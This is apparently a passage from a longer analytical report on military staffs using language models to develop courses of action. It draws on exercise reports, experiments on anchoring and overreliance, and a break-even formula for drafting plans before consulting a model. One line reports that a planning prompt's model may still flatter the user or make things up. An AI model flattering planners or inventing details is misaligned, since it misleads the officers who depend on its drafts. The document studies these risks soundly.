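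Militaries have also used language models in real operations. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury.

No one seems to have published how often any of these tools produces unsound COAs. Their models are probably much better planners than the ones in COA-GPT or the staff college experiment, but the mistakes they still make may be harder to spot. A staff could roughly estimate its tool's error rate by giving the tool problems from past exercises, with the ground and the enemy described as they were before the fighting started, and having officers who know those exercises mark the drafts. Recording how long the marking took would also give an estimate of checking time.

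## Reports from staffs and staff colleges

The timed trials show little about how a staff should divide a day of planning between people and a model. Several staffs have described doing this in exercises. Their accounts are less rigorous than the experiments, and many come from officers who wanted the tools to succeed. But these officers planned against deadlines, and in the best-documented case real battalions were waiting for the order.

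### A brigade's clock at Fort Polk

In April 2026, the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division fought a training battle at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three captains on its staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described the planning in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. The staff produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each, which the captains say complied with the one-third/two-thirds rule. If so, the brigade had at least 69 hours before each operation.

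When the division's order arrived, officers fed it to an AI tool that listed the order's stated and implied tasks, the limits on what the brigade could do, and the deadlines. They checked the list and sent the battalions a warning order within an hour. In a press roundtable transcribed in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026), the brigade's commander, Col. Ryan Bell, said it took under half an hour. A second tool then drafted parts of the mission analysis for the staff to correct.

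The plans officer worked out each course of action on the map with the commander and the operations officer, without asking a model for options. For one defensive operation, in the twelfth hour of planning, the plans officer talked through the scheme into a headset for 20 minutes, covering the terrain, routes, objectives and branches, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Software transcribed the discussion, and thirty minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order in the Army's format.

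By the Army's percentages, a staff with 23 hours would finish COA development halfway through the twelfth hour. The brigade therefore seems to have drafted its COAs at about the normal pace and saved time on writing. Bell said the staff used the time saved for wargaming, which averaged a little over four hours. Neither account specifies whether the wargame came before or after the spoken walkthrough. If it came before, the staff drafted its COAs faster than normal.

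The length of the walkthrough matters too. At an ordinary speaking pace, a 20-minute walkthrough runs to more than 2,500 words, so the officers had already made most of the tactical decisions when the model started writing. A staff that dictated two sentences about a southern crossing and asked for a full order would leave many of those decisions to the model.

A brigade on a 24-hour timeline has 96 minutes to produce its order. If the walkthrough and the draft still took 50 minutes, the staff would have 46 left to find and fix mistakes.

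### Why the model did not draft the courses of action

The captains and their commander, Bell, gave different reasons for keeping the model out of COA development. The captains saw this as the step where a headquarters decides what is decisive, where to mass its forces and how much risk to take, and they held that those decisions belong to the commander. Bell agreed that the commander's intent was his own responsibility, but he objected to model-drafted COAs because, he said, language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space".

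The difference matters for anyone copying the brigade because Bell's reason could stop applying as models improve, while the captains' reason would hold even for a model that read terrain perfectly. Neither Bell nor the captains mentioned anchoring. No published account describes a trial of model-drafted COAs during the rotation, although the headline of Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) suggests that the brigade ran one.

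The captains' recommendations are also slightly less strict than their own practice. They want units to prohibit AI from writing the commander's intent or choosing the decisive operation "without explicit human validation". A hurried staff could read that as permission to let the model choose the crossing site as long as someone approves it.

The brigade did use AI to challenge its plans. The executive officer had a tool write pointed questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main effort broke through 30 minutes early, and took them to the meeting where the staff synchronized the plan. Questions like these can expose a weakness without giving the staff a rival scheme to anchor on, but they are less likely than a rival scheme to reveal that a different crossing would have been better.

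### Errors in the drafts

The captains reported that AI output contained wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (lines on the map that commanders use to coordinate movement), and plausibly named control measures that were not in the original order. Some calculations of movement time were off by 30 to 60 minutes. In the river example, an error that large could leave a battalion on the far bank waiting for a bridge that is still on the road.

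The section chiefs caught these errors, and the captains credit training and discipline. Drafting first probably helped too. An officer who has just placed the phase lines on a map is more likely to notice when a paragraph puts them in the wrong order than one who has no earlier version to compare with the model's plan. The captains did not make this argument, though, and they did not report how many errors there were or how long they took to find, so nobody can say how many got through.

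### How much the rotation shows

The rotation is good evidence that a brigade staff can draw its own COAs, use AI for much of the paperwork, and still leave its battalions two-thirds of the time. Bell said that brigades at Fort Polk normally publish their defensive order about when the enemy's reconnaissance begins. His brigade published its order 72 hours earlier. If that order also took 23 hours, the headquarters used about a quarter of the available time. The battalions put in all their planned obstacles, rehearsed, and then added more.

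It is much weaker evidence that AI was responsible. No second brigade planned the same operations without the tools, and the comparison with other brigades comes from the brigade's own officers, drawing on their experience. The brigade had also spent a year building AI into its planning, with each staff section training its own chatbot on doctrine and the unit's formats. It also worked under conditions that would help any staff plan faster. Its main command post, which did most of the planning, stayed at an airfield for the first four days, and Bell said the enemy never located either of his command posts.

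The captains warn that the tools ran on connected, unclassified networks. In a war, the enemy would try to cut those connections, and classified plans could not go into commercial software. The captains advise staffs to rehearse planning without AI, which is easier for a staff that still drafts its own COAs. Bell had applied a similar idea to infantry training, where units ran their first live-fire exercises without digital systems and got the systems back afterward.

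The rotation also leaves the question of anchoring open. The staff apparently never compared its COAs with one from a model, so nobody knows whether it would have clung to its own plan or dropped it for a more polished one. The brigade could have made that comparison with very little effort by having a model draft a COA and withholding it until the staff had finished its own.

### Framing through mission analysis

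A staff can draw every COA by hand and still start from a model's description of the problem. Suppose the division orders the brigade to keep the highway open for supplies, and an AI tool lists seizing the highway crossing as an implied task. A plan to cross in the south then appears to fail the mission before anyone has sketched it. The captains' officers validated the extracted tasks, but checking a list is better for catching tasks the model invented than tasks it left out.

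They saw the influence of a draft as a benefit. They wrote that a staff with a structured draft under deadline behaves "fundamentally differently" from one facing empty paragraphs at hour four. That is probably true, but the same influence would also start to anchor the staff to the draft.

In a staff college experiment that compared two students using AI agents with 14 working without them, one of the agents wrote the problem statement, the mission statement and proposed criteria for evaluating COAs, according to *Enhancing Mission Analysis*. Staffs set criteria early to keep the comparison fair, but if a model writes them and later drafts a COA, the staff may judge the model's plan by criteria the same model wrote. The article acknowledges the risk that staffs will accept fluent output uncritically and says that training and human validation reduce it, but the experiment didn't test whether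 they do.

Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College also used a model most in mission analysis. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, drew on surveys and the vendor's usage data from four planning exercises in the 2024–25 academic year. Use fell in the later steps of the joint planning process, although students who kept using the tool reported getting better answers.

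Chapa and Cantu offer several explanations. Mission analysis calls for many ideas, while later steps narrow them down. Students in small groups also tended to ask each other instead of the model, and many who were keen at first got frustrated because they didn't know how to get useful output. An Army artillery officer was much more eager to use the model when the exercise put him outside his specialty, as a logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, more students worked in their own specialties, and those who consulted the model often found its answers redundant.

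That pattern makes sense for learning, but it makes checking difficult, because people turned to the model where they knew least and were least able to spot a bad answer. In a brigade with no experienced engineer, the staff would probably rely most on the model's assessment of the riverbanks and check it least.

Chapa and Cantu want more use of AI. They recommend that planning teams compare their own analysis with a model's at set points, including mission analysis, comparison of courses of action, and risk assessment. This is close to having the staff draft first, because a team needs its own analysis before it can compare the two.

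The headquarters above can also set the frame. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes a two-week exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which 61 students acted as a division staff. A model generated much of what the corps above them would have sent. The officer running the corps cell was a medical specialist with little experience of targeting. Intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages, when in earlier years they had rarely exceeded three, and they included updates to the commander's intent. The article presents this depth as a success but warns that such products can be long and shallow. A division staff that gets 20 pages instead of three is more likely to ask a model to summarize them, which would put a second layer of AI between the planners and the problem.

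Staffs can partly remedy this by having one or two officers read the order itself and write down the main tasks and limits before they open the extracted list. In the river example, the engineer and the plans officer could do this while someone else sends the warning order.

### Bringing the model in at the wargame

Other students at the Command and General Staff College wrote their courses of action first, then used a model to wargame them. *Accelerating Decision-Making*, in Small Wars Journal, describes their exercise, in which the model acted as umpire for two courses of action, using doctrine, the order and handbooks on both sides' capabilities.

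In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down an enemy force of more than five companies. The model's result left the battalion at 75 percent of its combat power and the enemy at 40 percent, which the staff thought too optimistic. When they asked for its reasoning, they found that it had counted the full effect of the available aircraft and artillery. The staff had unknowingly assumed that this support would have only marginal effects.

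They ran the turn again with different assumptions. The battalion finished at 65 percent with marginal artillery and effective air support, 70 percent with effective artillery and marginal air support, and 55 percent with both marginal.

The article concludes that these reruns proved the model's logic sound, but they show only that its results moved in a sensible direction when the inputs changed, not that 75 percent was realistic. More usefully, the disagreement made the staff state an assumption that affected the whole plan. The staff could disagree because it already had its own expectation of how the fight would go. Planners who had asked the model for the COA and the forecast together might have accepted both.

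In the same wargame, the results also depended on how much detail the request gave. For the first COA, the staff described every friendly action in detail, and the results consistently favored their own side. For the second, they tried both a detailed request and a shorter one that gave only the main effort and key tasks, and judged the shorter one's results far more realistic. A staff that described its own COA in detail and a rival COA briefly could therefore make its own look better by accident, which is another reason to cut both to the same few lines.

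Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) adds a comparison with groups that worked without AI. Two groups of 16 students spent three days developing COAs for a Pacific campaign, then wargamed them with a model on November 12, 2025. The two groups completed nine turns in total in under three hours, while groups without AI finished one or two. The article reports a fivefold gain, but the gain per group may have been smaller if the two groups worked separately.

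The model helped with content as well as speed. In the sixth turn, it identified a fuel shortage that the logistics planners had missed. The students also corrected it repeatedly, for example by making enemy missiles deadlier when it underestimated them. But they met for only 60 to 90 seconds each turn to validate 800 to 1,200 words of output. Reading that much takes three to five minutes at 250 words a minute, so the group probably relied on a few people who had read the output closely.

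If a model can shorten the wargame this much, a staff could make up the 20 minutes it spent on its own draft. But the students had three days to develop their courses of action and had trained on the tool beforehand, so a brigade short on time may not see the same gain.

### The case for starting with the model

Many officers would rather begin with a language model's draft. The 41st Field Artillery Brigade in Germany, commanded by Col. Frank Maxwell, tested an Army language model called CamoGPT with V Corps during a five-day training cycle in May 2025. Maxwell, Roger and Davis report in *Finding Blind Spots, Gaining Tempo* that CamoGPT produced workable plans for artillery and rocket strikes in under five minutes. They recommend using such drafts as a baseline so that planners can spend their time on analysis, refinement and synchronization.

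There is a good argument for using CamoGPT in targeting. A targeting staff has to keep track of target lists, sensors, ammunition and resupply around the clock, and tired people lose track. CamoGPT's drafts exposed gaps in surveillance, mistakes in the order of strikes, and points where supplies would run short. The model could not analyze terrain or interpret the commander's intent, and it was weak on deception and on synchronizing fires with maneuver. Those weaknesses would matter more in planning a river crossing than in drawing up a list of targets.

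The pilot differs slightly from the method Maxwell and colleagues recommend, because planners also developed their own COAs and the team compared them with the model's. A staff that only refined the model's baseline would have no second set to compare it with, and so would lose an easy way to notice that a draft lacked a deception plan.

In *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major*, Champion (2025), an Army lieutenant colonel, advises staff officers to have a model draft the problem statement before the first planning session, generate three courses of action, and then improve them through conversation. He argues from workload, since the Army is cutting headquarters staff without cutting the work. He compares the model to a junior officer whose work needs coaching and checking, and warns that a model used badly becomes a "Cognitive Couch" that erodes mental discipline.

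His example of COA generation concerns how to organize a new command, a problem a staff can revisit for weeks. Coaching works when there is time for several rounds. A brigade with 96 minutes for COA development may manage one or two, and its final COA will probably be closer to the first draft.

Small staffs have the strongest practical reason to start with a model. The Marine Corps Association's *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction* notes that student groups at the Marines' Expeditionary Warfare School have to do planning work that larger staffs with support sections normally share. A group in which nobody can plan logistics is better off with a model's logistics plan than with none. But the group could choose its own crossing site and main effort before asking the model for the parts it cannot write.

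Experts from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, told Breaking Defense (2023) that checking a draft takes a person much less time than writing one from scratch. This is surely true of formatting and grammar, but for a COA it depends on what the checker already knows. The section chiefs at Fort Polk were checking an order that expressed their own plan, which is easier than judging somebody else's.

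The case for early AI options is stronger in logistics. Gen. Randall Reed, who heads US Transportation Command, said in DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026) that AI lets his command give other commanders options sooner, so they can develop their own schemes of maneuver faster. Planners can check a route against distances, aircraft and sea conditions, and a worldwide network has more possible routes than people can draw by hand. However, the commander who receives those options starts from a set that a model helped to choose, and might never consider a scheme that needs a route outside it.

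Some proposals fall between the two approaches. A writer for the Australian Army's professional website, The Cove, suggests that AI could turn the commander's visualization of the battle into plans for the staff to amend. The DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory has given COA-GPT a shared map that leaders can draw on to direct the software. In both cases a person contributes the first idea, but the protection this gives depends on how much that person specifies. A leader who only circles the ridge leaves the most important choice, where to cross, to the model, whereas drawing an arrow through the southern site settles it.

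*Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, a US Army War College publication, argues that the military will underuse generative AI if it only speeds up existing processes. This is also an objection to the Fort Polk approach as a whole, because the 3rd Brigade largely kept its existing process and sped it up. A staff that never asks its model for a COA will never learn if the model has become better at drafting than its planners. Withholding the model's draft until the planners have written their own meets this objection with little downside, since the staff still sees what the model can do.

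### Arguing with the model

Some staffs consult the model first and then challenge its output. Noll and McConnell (2026), in *Designing AI Integration*, describe a student group at the Command and General Staff College that had no intelligence officer. The students had to use 40 pieces of information, which arrived one at a time, to work out which of five courses of action the enemy was following. They gave Claude the scenario documents and detailed instructions, and it updated its assessment after each new piece. About every ten pieces, it also built a tracker for the students to debate.

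The students thought Claude gave too little weight to enemy bridging equipment on one route, but they let its assessment stand so that they could test a contrary view against later evidence. After all 40 pieces, its report put the enemy's most likely course at 60 to 65 percent and the one involving the bridging equipment at 30 to 35 percent, with a warning not to discount the latter. Noll and McConnell believe the debate deepened the students' understanding, because they either saw a connection they had missed or had to show why the model was wrong.

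This is a reasonable defense of consulting the model first. Evidence that arrives in pieces gives people many chances to change their minds, and probabilities, unlike a finished plan, leave room for a second possibility. But Noll and McConnell do not report which side was right, and they had no group that formed its own estimate first. Arguing also takes time, and a staff drafting a COA at midnight may not have the energy for it.

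Denzel, a Marine planner at US Forces Japan, describes using models, mostly Claude on classified networks, throughout the planning of a long campaign. The planners regularly asked the models for competing ways to define the headquarters' roles and missions. Each version was tidy and defensible, but each had a different flaw, usually that it subordinated one of the command's roles to another. The planners eventually recommended that the commander keep three separate roles instead of forcing them into one structure.

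Denzel supports early use of a language model, arguing that planners have less reason to defend their first version when they can produce another with almost no effort. They can quickly discard weak versions and look for the choice hidden in each one. He has also seen staffs using the same tools mistake a coherent recommendation for a decision. He recommends showing commanders each version with an analysis of where it fails.

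Doctors in the sepsis trial who saw several AI options did little better than doctors without AI, which is some reason for caution. The planners in Japan may have done better because they knew their command well enough to see what each version distorted. They also had much more time. A hurried brigade could use a small part of the method by asking the model for one plan that crosses in the north and one that crosses in the south, then writing a sentence on how each would fail. But the staff would need to know about the southern site before they could ask for a plan that uses it.

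### A team that anchored

The clearest report of anchoring on a model comes from a wargame at the US Army War College on July 18, 2025. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) write in *AI Command and Staff* that one team used Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o, to help design an operation in the Pacific. The model's first recommendation looked valid but ignored limits on resources. Thirty minutes into play, the team realized that the plan could not work. Even then, one member deferred to the model, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

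Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem before taking it to a model. Their own case shows that waiting may not be enough. The organizers discouraged the team from using AI at the outset, and the team asked it for solutions as soon as the rules allowed. Wilcox and Metcalf don't report that the team had written down a plan by then. If it hadn't, it had no plan of its own to compare with the model's recommendation, despite the delay. A rule that only delays use of the model by 20 minutes could fail in the same way, so the staff should have to write a course of action before using it.

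Wilcox and Metcalf rightly call their evidence anecdotal. They describe one team using an older model, and no comparison team played the same game starting from its own draft. The players also found the flaw eventually, but on a brigade's timeline 30 minutes is nearly a third of the time for COA development.

A second War College exercise, on July 1, 2025, points to a limit of drafting first. Students training as Army strategists wrote US policy proposals after a fictional Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, so they had not simply followed it. But the lead facilitator noticed that they had left out Taiwan, which was also missing from the model's responses. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such systems cannot reason about situations without precedent, but one omission, which the students also made, is weak evidence for that.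 People and a model working from the same documents can overlook the same thing, and a staff will not discover the omission by comparing their drafts.

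## Comparing the orders of work in hours and risk

A brigade with 24 hours until a river crossing has 96 minutes to develop COAs, and a staff with a language model can divide that time in at least five ways. The timings below are invented. They assume the staff works from 10:24 p.m. to midnight and takes one COA to the wargame.

| Workflow | Work before seeing any model output | Checking, comparing or answering | Time left to finish the COA |
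|---|---|---|---|
| Full staff draft first | 1:10 | 0:15 | 0:11 |
| 30-minute staff sketch first | 0:30 | 0:20 | 0:46 |
| Sketch with a withheld model draft | 0:30 | 0:15 | 0:51 |
| Model-first | 0:01 | 0:25 | 1:10 |
| Model only questions the staff's sketch | 0:30 | 0:25 | 0:41 |

### Five ways to spend 96 minutes

With a full draft, the staff picks the crossing site, assigns the battalions, fits artillery and supply around them and writes the statement before anyone opens the model. The officers then know their plan well, but the model's draft doesn't arrive until 11:34. If it shows that the other site is better, the staff has only 11 minutes to start again and would probably keep its own plan. This workflow suits a headquarters that has days to plan, or one that wants the model mainly for writing up the order, as the 101st Airborne's brigade did at Fort Polk.

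With a sketch, the staff writes down only the essentials, such as the crossing site and the main effort. An officer then gives the model the mission analysis but not the sketch. The staff compares its sketch with the model's plan and develops whichever it prefers, or a mixture of the two.

Withholding the model's draft saves perhaps five minutes, because one officer checks it while the others sketch courses of action. But the staff loses that officer's ideas, since anyone who has read the draft should not take part in the sketching.

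Model-first work leaves by far the most time for detail. Its main weakness is that people are bad at noticing what a draft leaves out, and models leave out a lot. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on mission analysis for ten fictional crises. Each model read ten to twelve planning documents and wrote a brief, which an AI judge marked against a list of points that planning experts had written. The best model got 62 percent of them right. Of the points that models missed, 60 percent were left out entirely, and only 1.6 percent were stated incorrectly or without support. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments in a table, and Claude Opus 5 wrote "willing regional partners". An officer checking that brief for mistakes would find nothing to correct, but would see the gap at once if they had already listed the partners.

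The benchmark had no briefs written by human planners, so human staffs might omit just as much. It also covers joint mission analysis, which is a different product from a brigade's COA. Still, if a model's COAs have similar omissions, comparing them with another draft would reveal the gaps better than careful reading would.

### What a 30-minute sketch costs

A 30-minute sketch would take about 10 percent of the 4 hours and 48 minutes that a headquarters has to develop courses of action on a 72-hour timeline. It would take 31 percent of the 96 minutes available on a 24-hour timeline, and 63 percent of the 48 minutes available on a 12-hour timeline. On a 6-hour timeline, the staff has only 24 minutes for the whole step, so the sketch would not fit.

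Those shares overstate the added time for a staff that draws its COAs by hand anyway. For a staff that would otherwise start with the model, the added time is what it spends on the human work it would have skipped and on comparing the two plans, minus any time the sketch saves in checking.

The DASH-3 trial gives a rough idea of the work skipped. Nellis Air Force Base reported that software cut the crews' 19 minutes by up to 90 percent, or about 17 minutes of human work per problem. In the invented timetable, a staff that sketches first and withholds the model's draft has 19 fewer minutes to finish its COA than a model-first staff. The gap is less than 30 minutes because the model-first staff must spend 25 minutes checking a plan it did not draw. The gap could easily be larger if comparing the two plans led to an argument.

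The best order also seems to depend on how much time people have compared with what the task needs. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people online to play city council members. A company had polluted the town's water and was offering to help clean it up if the town dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some of them unreliable or irrelevant, and wrote an essay defending their decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, while people in a pilot without a time limit had taken about 20. Some could use GPT-4o for only the first third of the time, some for only the last third, some throughout, and some not at all. Essays were scored mainly on valid arguments from the documents.

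| Access to the model | Average score with 10 minutes | Average score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the model from the start did clearly better than those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, those who got it at the end did better. Each difference between the 30-minute groups could be due to chance, but the change in pattern between the two time limits is unlikely to be.

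With the additional 20 minutes, people who worked alone first wrote 1.8 more arguments that the model hadn't given them than their hurried counterparts did. People who had the model throughout wrote only 0.07 more. This should worry a model-first staff, because the main advantage of its timetable is about 20 extra minutes to improve the plan.

Participants with late access scored no higher than people with no model, but their essays became less one-sided, because some who had argued only against the offer added points in its favor after consulting the model. A model's draft might similarly give a staff that sketches first a reason to take the other crossing seriously.

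The experiment resembles staff work only loosely. Its participants were members of the public working alone, and the late group had the model for only about the last three minutes of a 10-minute task, while a staff could keep using it until its deadline. In testing, Zhi and colleagues also found no case of the model misreporting the documents, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people handle bad advice. But the ratio of time available to time needed is useful. People did better starting with the model when they had half the time the task needed, and tended to do better starting alone when they had one and a half times the time it needed. A staff that knows from training that a decent COA takes it an hour could apply that ratio to its own deadline. With 24 minutes, it should probably start with the model, and with 96 minutes, it has enough time to start alone.

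### A model that only questions the staff's idea

A staff can also use a model without asking it for a COA. In RealClearWire's *Stimulating Creativity in Human-Machine Teams* (2026), Luke Herrington, who teaches at the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, proposed a prompt called HWIT ("Here's What I Think") that comes close to this.

The user names the task, gives the background and writes down their own idea. The user then tells the model to restate the idea in different words and ask a set number of questions that would improve it. The user can also ask for weak points, hidden assumptions or alternatives. The template ends with an instruction to produce nothing until the user has answered every question.

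In the river example, a planner would type in the plan for the southern crossing, including the feint at the highway and the midnight deadline for the bridge. The model's reply might include a question about how many bridging trucks the farm track can carry before it breaks up. If nobody knows, the staff can have the engineers check while there is still time.

Herrington argues that models mostly produce conventional ideas and that people stop thinking when they can leave it to a model. An enemy with a similar model could also guess the plans of a staff that relies on one too heavily. This danger is probably small for a single crossing, since the enemy wouldn't have the brigade's order or its locations. But even without the order, the enemy could guess that a model would recommend the site with the good road.

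The prompt has limits, several of which Herrington admits. The model may still flatter the user or make things up, and it won't challenge the user's biases unless asked. An officer can bypass the exercise by writing "I don't know" as the starting idea, which is tempting late at night. Herrington reports no trial of whether the prompt improves plans. Used as written, the prompt also ends with the model producing the finished product, which leaves the staff with a polished version of its own idea and no second one. The staff could keep the model in a purely questioning role by stopping after its questions.

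Questions are particularly useful late at night. When tired officers answer "no change" in a wargame, Pitts advises that the best reply is to ask whether they are sure and then name something specific. A model can do this too, but it would be a mistake to treat its list of questions as complete. In tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, models got 72 percent of the points about limits on what the force may do, but only 38 percent of those about the decisions that lay ahead and where to watch for them. A model may therefore omit questions such as what the commander will do if the bridge isn't up by midnight.

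Evaluative AI is a broader version of the same idea. Miller (2023) introduced it in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against that option and any alternative you raise. Most decision-support software behaves like Bluster, and Miller wants it to behave like Prudence. On this view, making people answer before they see a recommendation is only a partial fix, because the software still justifies its own answer and gives little evidence about anyone else's.

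Miller cites a study of trainee anesthesiologists in which the best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Miller does not ask people to suspend judgment until all the evidence is in. A staff would be doing much the same as the best trainees if it sketched a southern crossing in half an hour and then asked a model for everything in the mission analysis that counted against it.

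In the one good experiment on this, Le, Miller and colleagues (*Towards the New XAI*, 2024) asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw evidence for and against each of the three prices, but no answer. A third saw the evidence for the AI's answer, but not the answer itself.

The AI was wrong about half of the houses. When it was wrong, people who saw its answer agreed with it 74 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for people who saw evidence on all three prices. When it was right, the first group rejected its answer 18 percent of the time and the second 24 percent. The third group avoided wrong answers about as well as the second but rejected right ones 41 percent of the time, apparently because people couldn't tell what the evidence supported. All three groups took about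 18 minutes.

Showing evidence for every option reduced overreliance a good deal, increased underreliance a little and took no extra time. But the participants were laypeople choosing among three given answers, and a staff has to come up with its own options. Evidence can also mislead as badly as a recommendation. In a follow-up, the evidence for one house pointed strongly to the wrong price, and everyone who saw it chose that price. A model that listed six true facts in favor of the highway but left out the third enemy company would mislead a staff in the same way.

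The equal times are a bit surprising, because Miller expected this approach to demand more mental effort and recommended it for important decisions where people have time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) makes the same recommendation. The times may have been equal because evidence about house prices is easier to weigh than evidence about riverbanks.

Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, count only a handful of attempts at such tools. In one, a language model supplies the arguments for and against in conversation. They propose laying out options and evidence as a network, weighting each link by how strongly one item supports or undermines another, and calculating a ranking from the weights. An engineer who thought the network gave the good road too much weight could lower it and see how the ranking changed.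 This would make disagreements easy to locate. But a ranking is close to a recommendation, and a hurried staff might well read only the top-ranked option.

A staff can try this with an ordinary model by giving it two sketched crossings and asking for the facts that support and undermine each, with a paragraph reference for each fact and no recommendation. The bigger drawback is that the model then discusses only the crossings the staff has thought of.

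### Choosing from the model's shortlist

A staff that consults the model first might hope to protect itself by asking for several courses of action and choosing among them. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) works out mathematically when such a choice helps.

In their setup there are n options, one of which is best. An algorithm ranks them all and shows a person its top k. The person also has a ranking, and picks the option among those k that they rank highest. Both rankings contain errors. The probability of a ranking with d pairs in the wrong order is proportional to e^(−φd), so each additional misordered pair makes a ranking less likely, and a higher φ means a more accurate ranker.

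Suppose the person ranks the options independently, is as accurate as the algorithm, and sees exactly two of the options. Donahue and colleagues prove that the person and the algorithm together then find the best option more often than either would alone.

They represent full anchoring by building the person's ranking around the algorithm's list instead of the true order. They prove that a fully anchored person choosing from a shortlist always does worse than the algorithm's first choice, however accurate either of them is. Such a person knows nothing that the algorithm doesn't, so when they depart from its first choice, they do so by accident and give up the option most likely to be best.

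When the algorithm shortlists two of three possible crossings and φ is 1 for both sides, it picks the best crossing 67 percent of the time on its own. A person choosing independently from its shortlist picks the best crossing 69 percent of the time, and a fully anchored person does so 55 percent of the time.

Taken literally, this means that a staff which can't help anchoring should adopt the language model's first COA and not spend time choosing. But the result rests on assumptions that don't fully fit a real staff. Full anchoring means ignoring everything one knows about the river, and no staff does that completely. When Donahue and colleagues simulated partial anchoring with five options, the person still helped as long as the anchoring was weak or the shortlist short. Their analysis also assumes the person can't add an option, repair one, or reject them all, and a staff can do all three.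 Finally, it scores only whether the person picks the single best option, so a decent second choice scores the same as a disastrous one.

However, one of their results is that when an algorithm shows two of three options to a person who is clearly less accurate than it is, the person lowers the odds of picking the best option, even without anchoring. If models become much better planners than the staffs that use them, a staff's independent choice among a model's COAs will start to do harm.

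### A break-even rule

A staff can compare the two orders of work by their expected losses. Let p be the chance that the model's draft is seriously flawed, a the chance that the staff adopts a flawed draft, and r the chance that it rejects a sound one. Both a and r depend on the order of work, so each is marked M for model-first or S for staff-first. L is the loss from adopting a flawed draft, and G is the loss from rejecting a sound one. Drafting first takes h extra hours, each of which adds a loss of c.

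The expected loss from working model-first is p·aM·L + (1 − p)·rM·G. The loss from working staff-first is p·aS·L + (1 − p)·rS·G + hc. Staff-first is therefore worth it when

p(aM − aS)L > hc + (1 − p)(rS − rM)G

The left side is the harm the staff avoids by catching more bad drafts, and the right side is the time it spends and the good drafts it throws away to catch them.

All values in this example are invented. Suppose the model's draft is seriously flawed 30 percent of the time. When it is flawed, a staff that consults the model first adopts it 60 percent of the time, and a staff that drafts its own courses of action first adopts it 40 percent of the time. Drafting first also makes the staff 10 percentage points more likely to reject a sound model draft. The penalty is 100 points for adopting a flawed draft, 20 for rejecting a sound one, and 5 for each hour of delay.

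The left side is 0.3 × 0.2 × 100, or 6 points. Rejecting sound drafts subtracts 0.7 × 0.1 × 20, or 1.4 points, leaving 4.6. At 5 points an hour, that justifies about 55 minutes of extra work. In the invented timetable, a sketch takes 19 to 24 minutes more than model-first work, well within that limit. A full draft takes 59 minutes more, which is slightly too long unless writing the whole plan makes the staff better at catching flaws than a sketch would.

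The next table shows how many extra minutes the staff can afford when p and c change and everything else stays the same.

| Chance of a serious flaw (p) | An hour costs 2 | An hour costs 5 | An hour costs 10 | An hour costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None |
| 10% | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 72 | 29 | 14 | 7 |
| 30% | 138 | 55 | 28 | 14 |
| 50% | 270 | 108 | 54 | 27 |

Drafting first is the worse choice when the flaw rate is below about 9 percent, even if it takes no time, because the staff throws away too many good drafts. If the sketch takes 30 extra minutes and each extra hour subtracts 5 points, drafting first is better only when the flaw rate is above about 20 percent. At a flaw rate of 30 percent, the same sketch is no longer worthwhile if each extra hour subtracts more than 9.2 points.

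A better tool can change p quickly. Henley reported that a single adjustment in DASH-2 raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. In the example, that change would cut the time worth spending on an independent draft from 55 minutes to about 2 minutes or less. At the 3 percent flaw rate of the best DASH-3 tool, an independent draft would not be worth any time.

At the other extreme, the briefs that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested contained three to five of the specific mistakes on the experts' list, about two of them critical. If one critical mistake makes a draft seriously flawed, p is close to 1. But this count is the least reliable part of the benchmark. The AI judge and a panel of planners agreed on only 64 percent of the critical mistakes they both checked, which isn't much better than chance, and the wording of those items had confused the graders.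 A more basic problem is that p depends on what a commander would call serious. For a COA, a sensible test is whether the flaw would change the choice of crossing site or main effort.

The harm from losing an hour of planning time, c, grows as more time is lost. The first 20 minutes may come out of polishing slides, and the next 20 out of the wargame. After that, the order goes out late and the platoons lose daylight. On a 6-hour timeline, a half-hour sketch would use up all the time for developing courses of action, so c is in practice very large.

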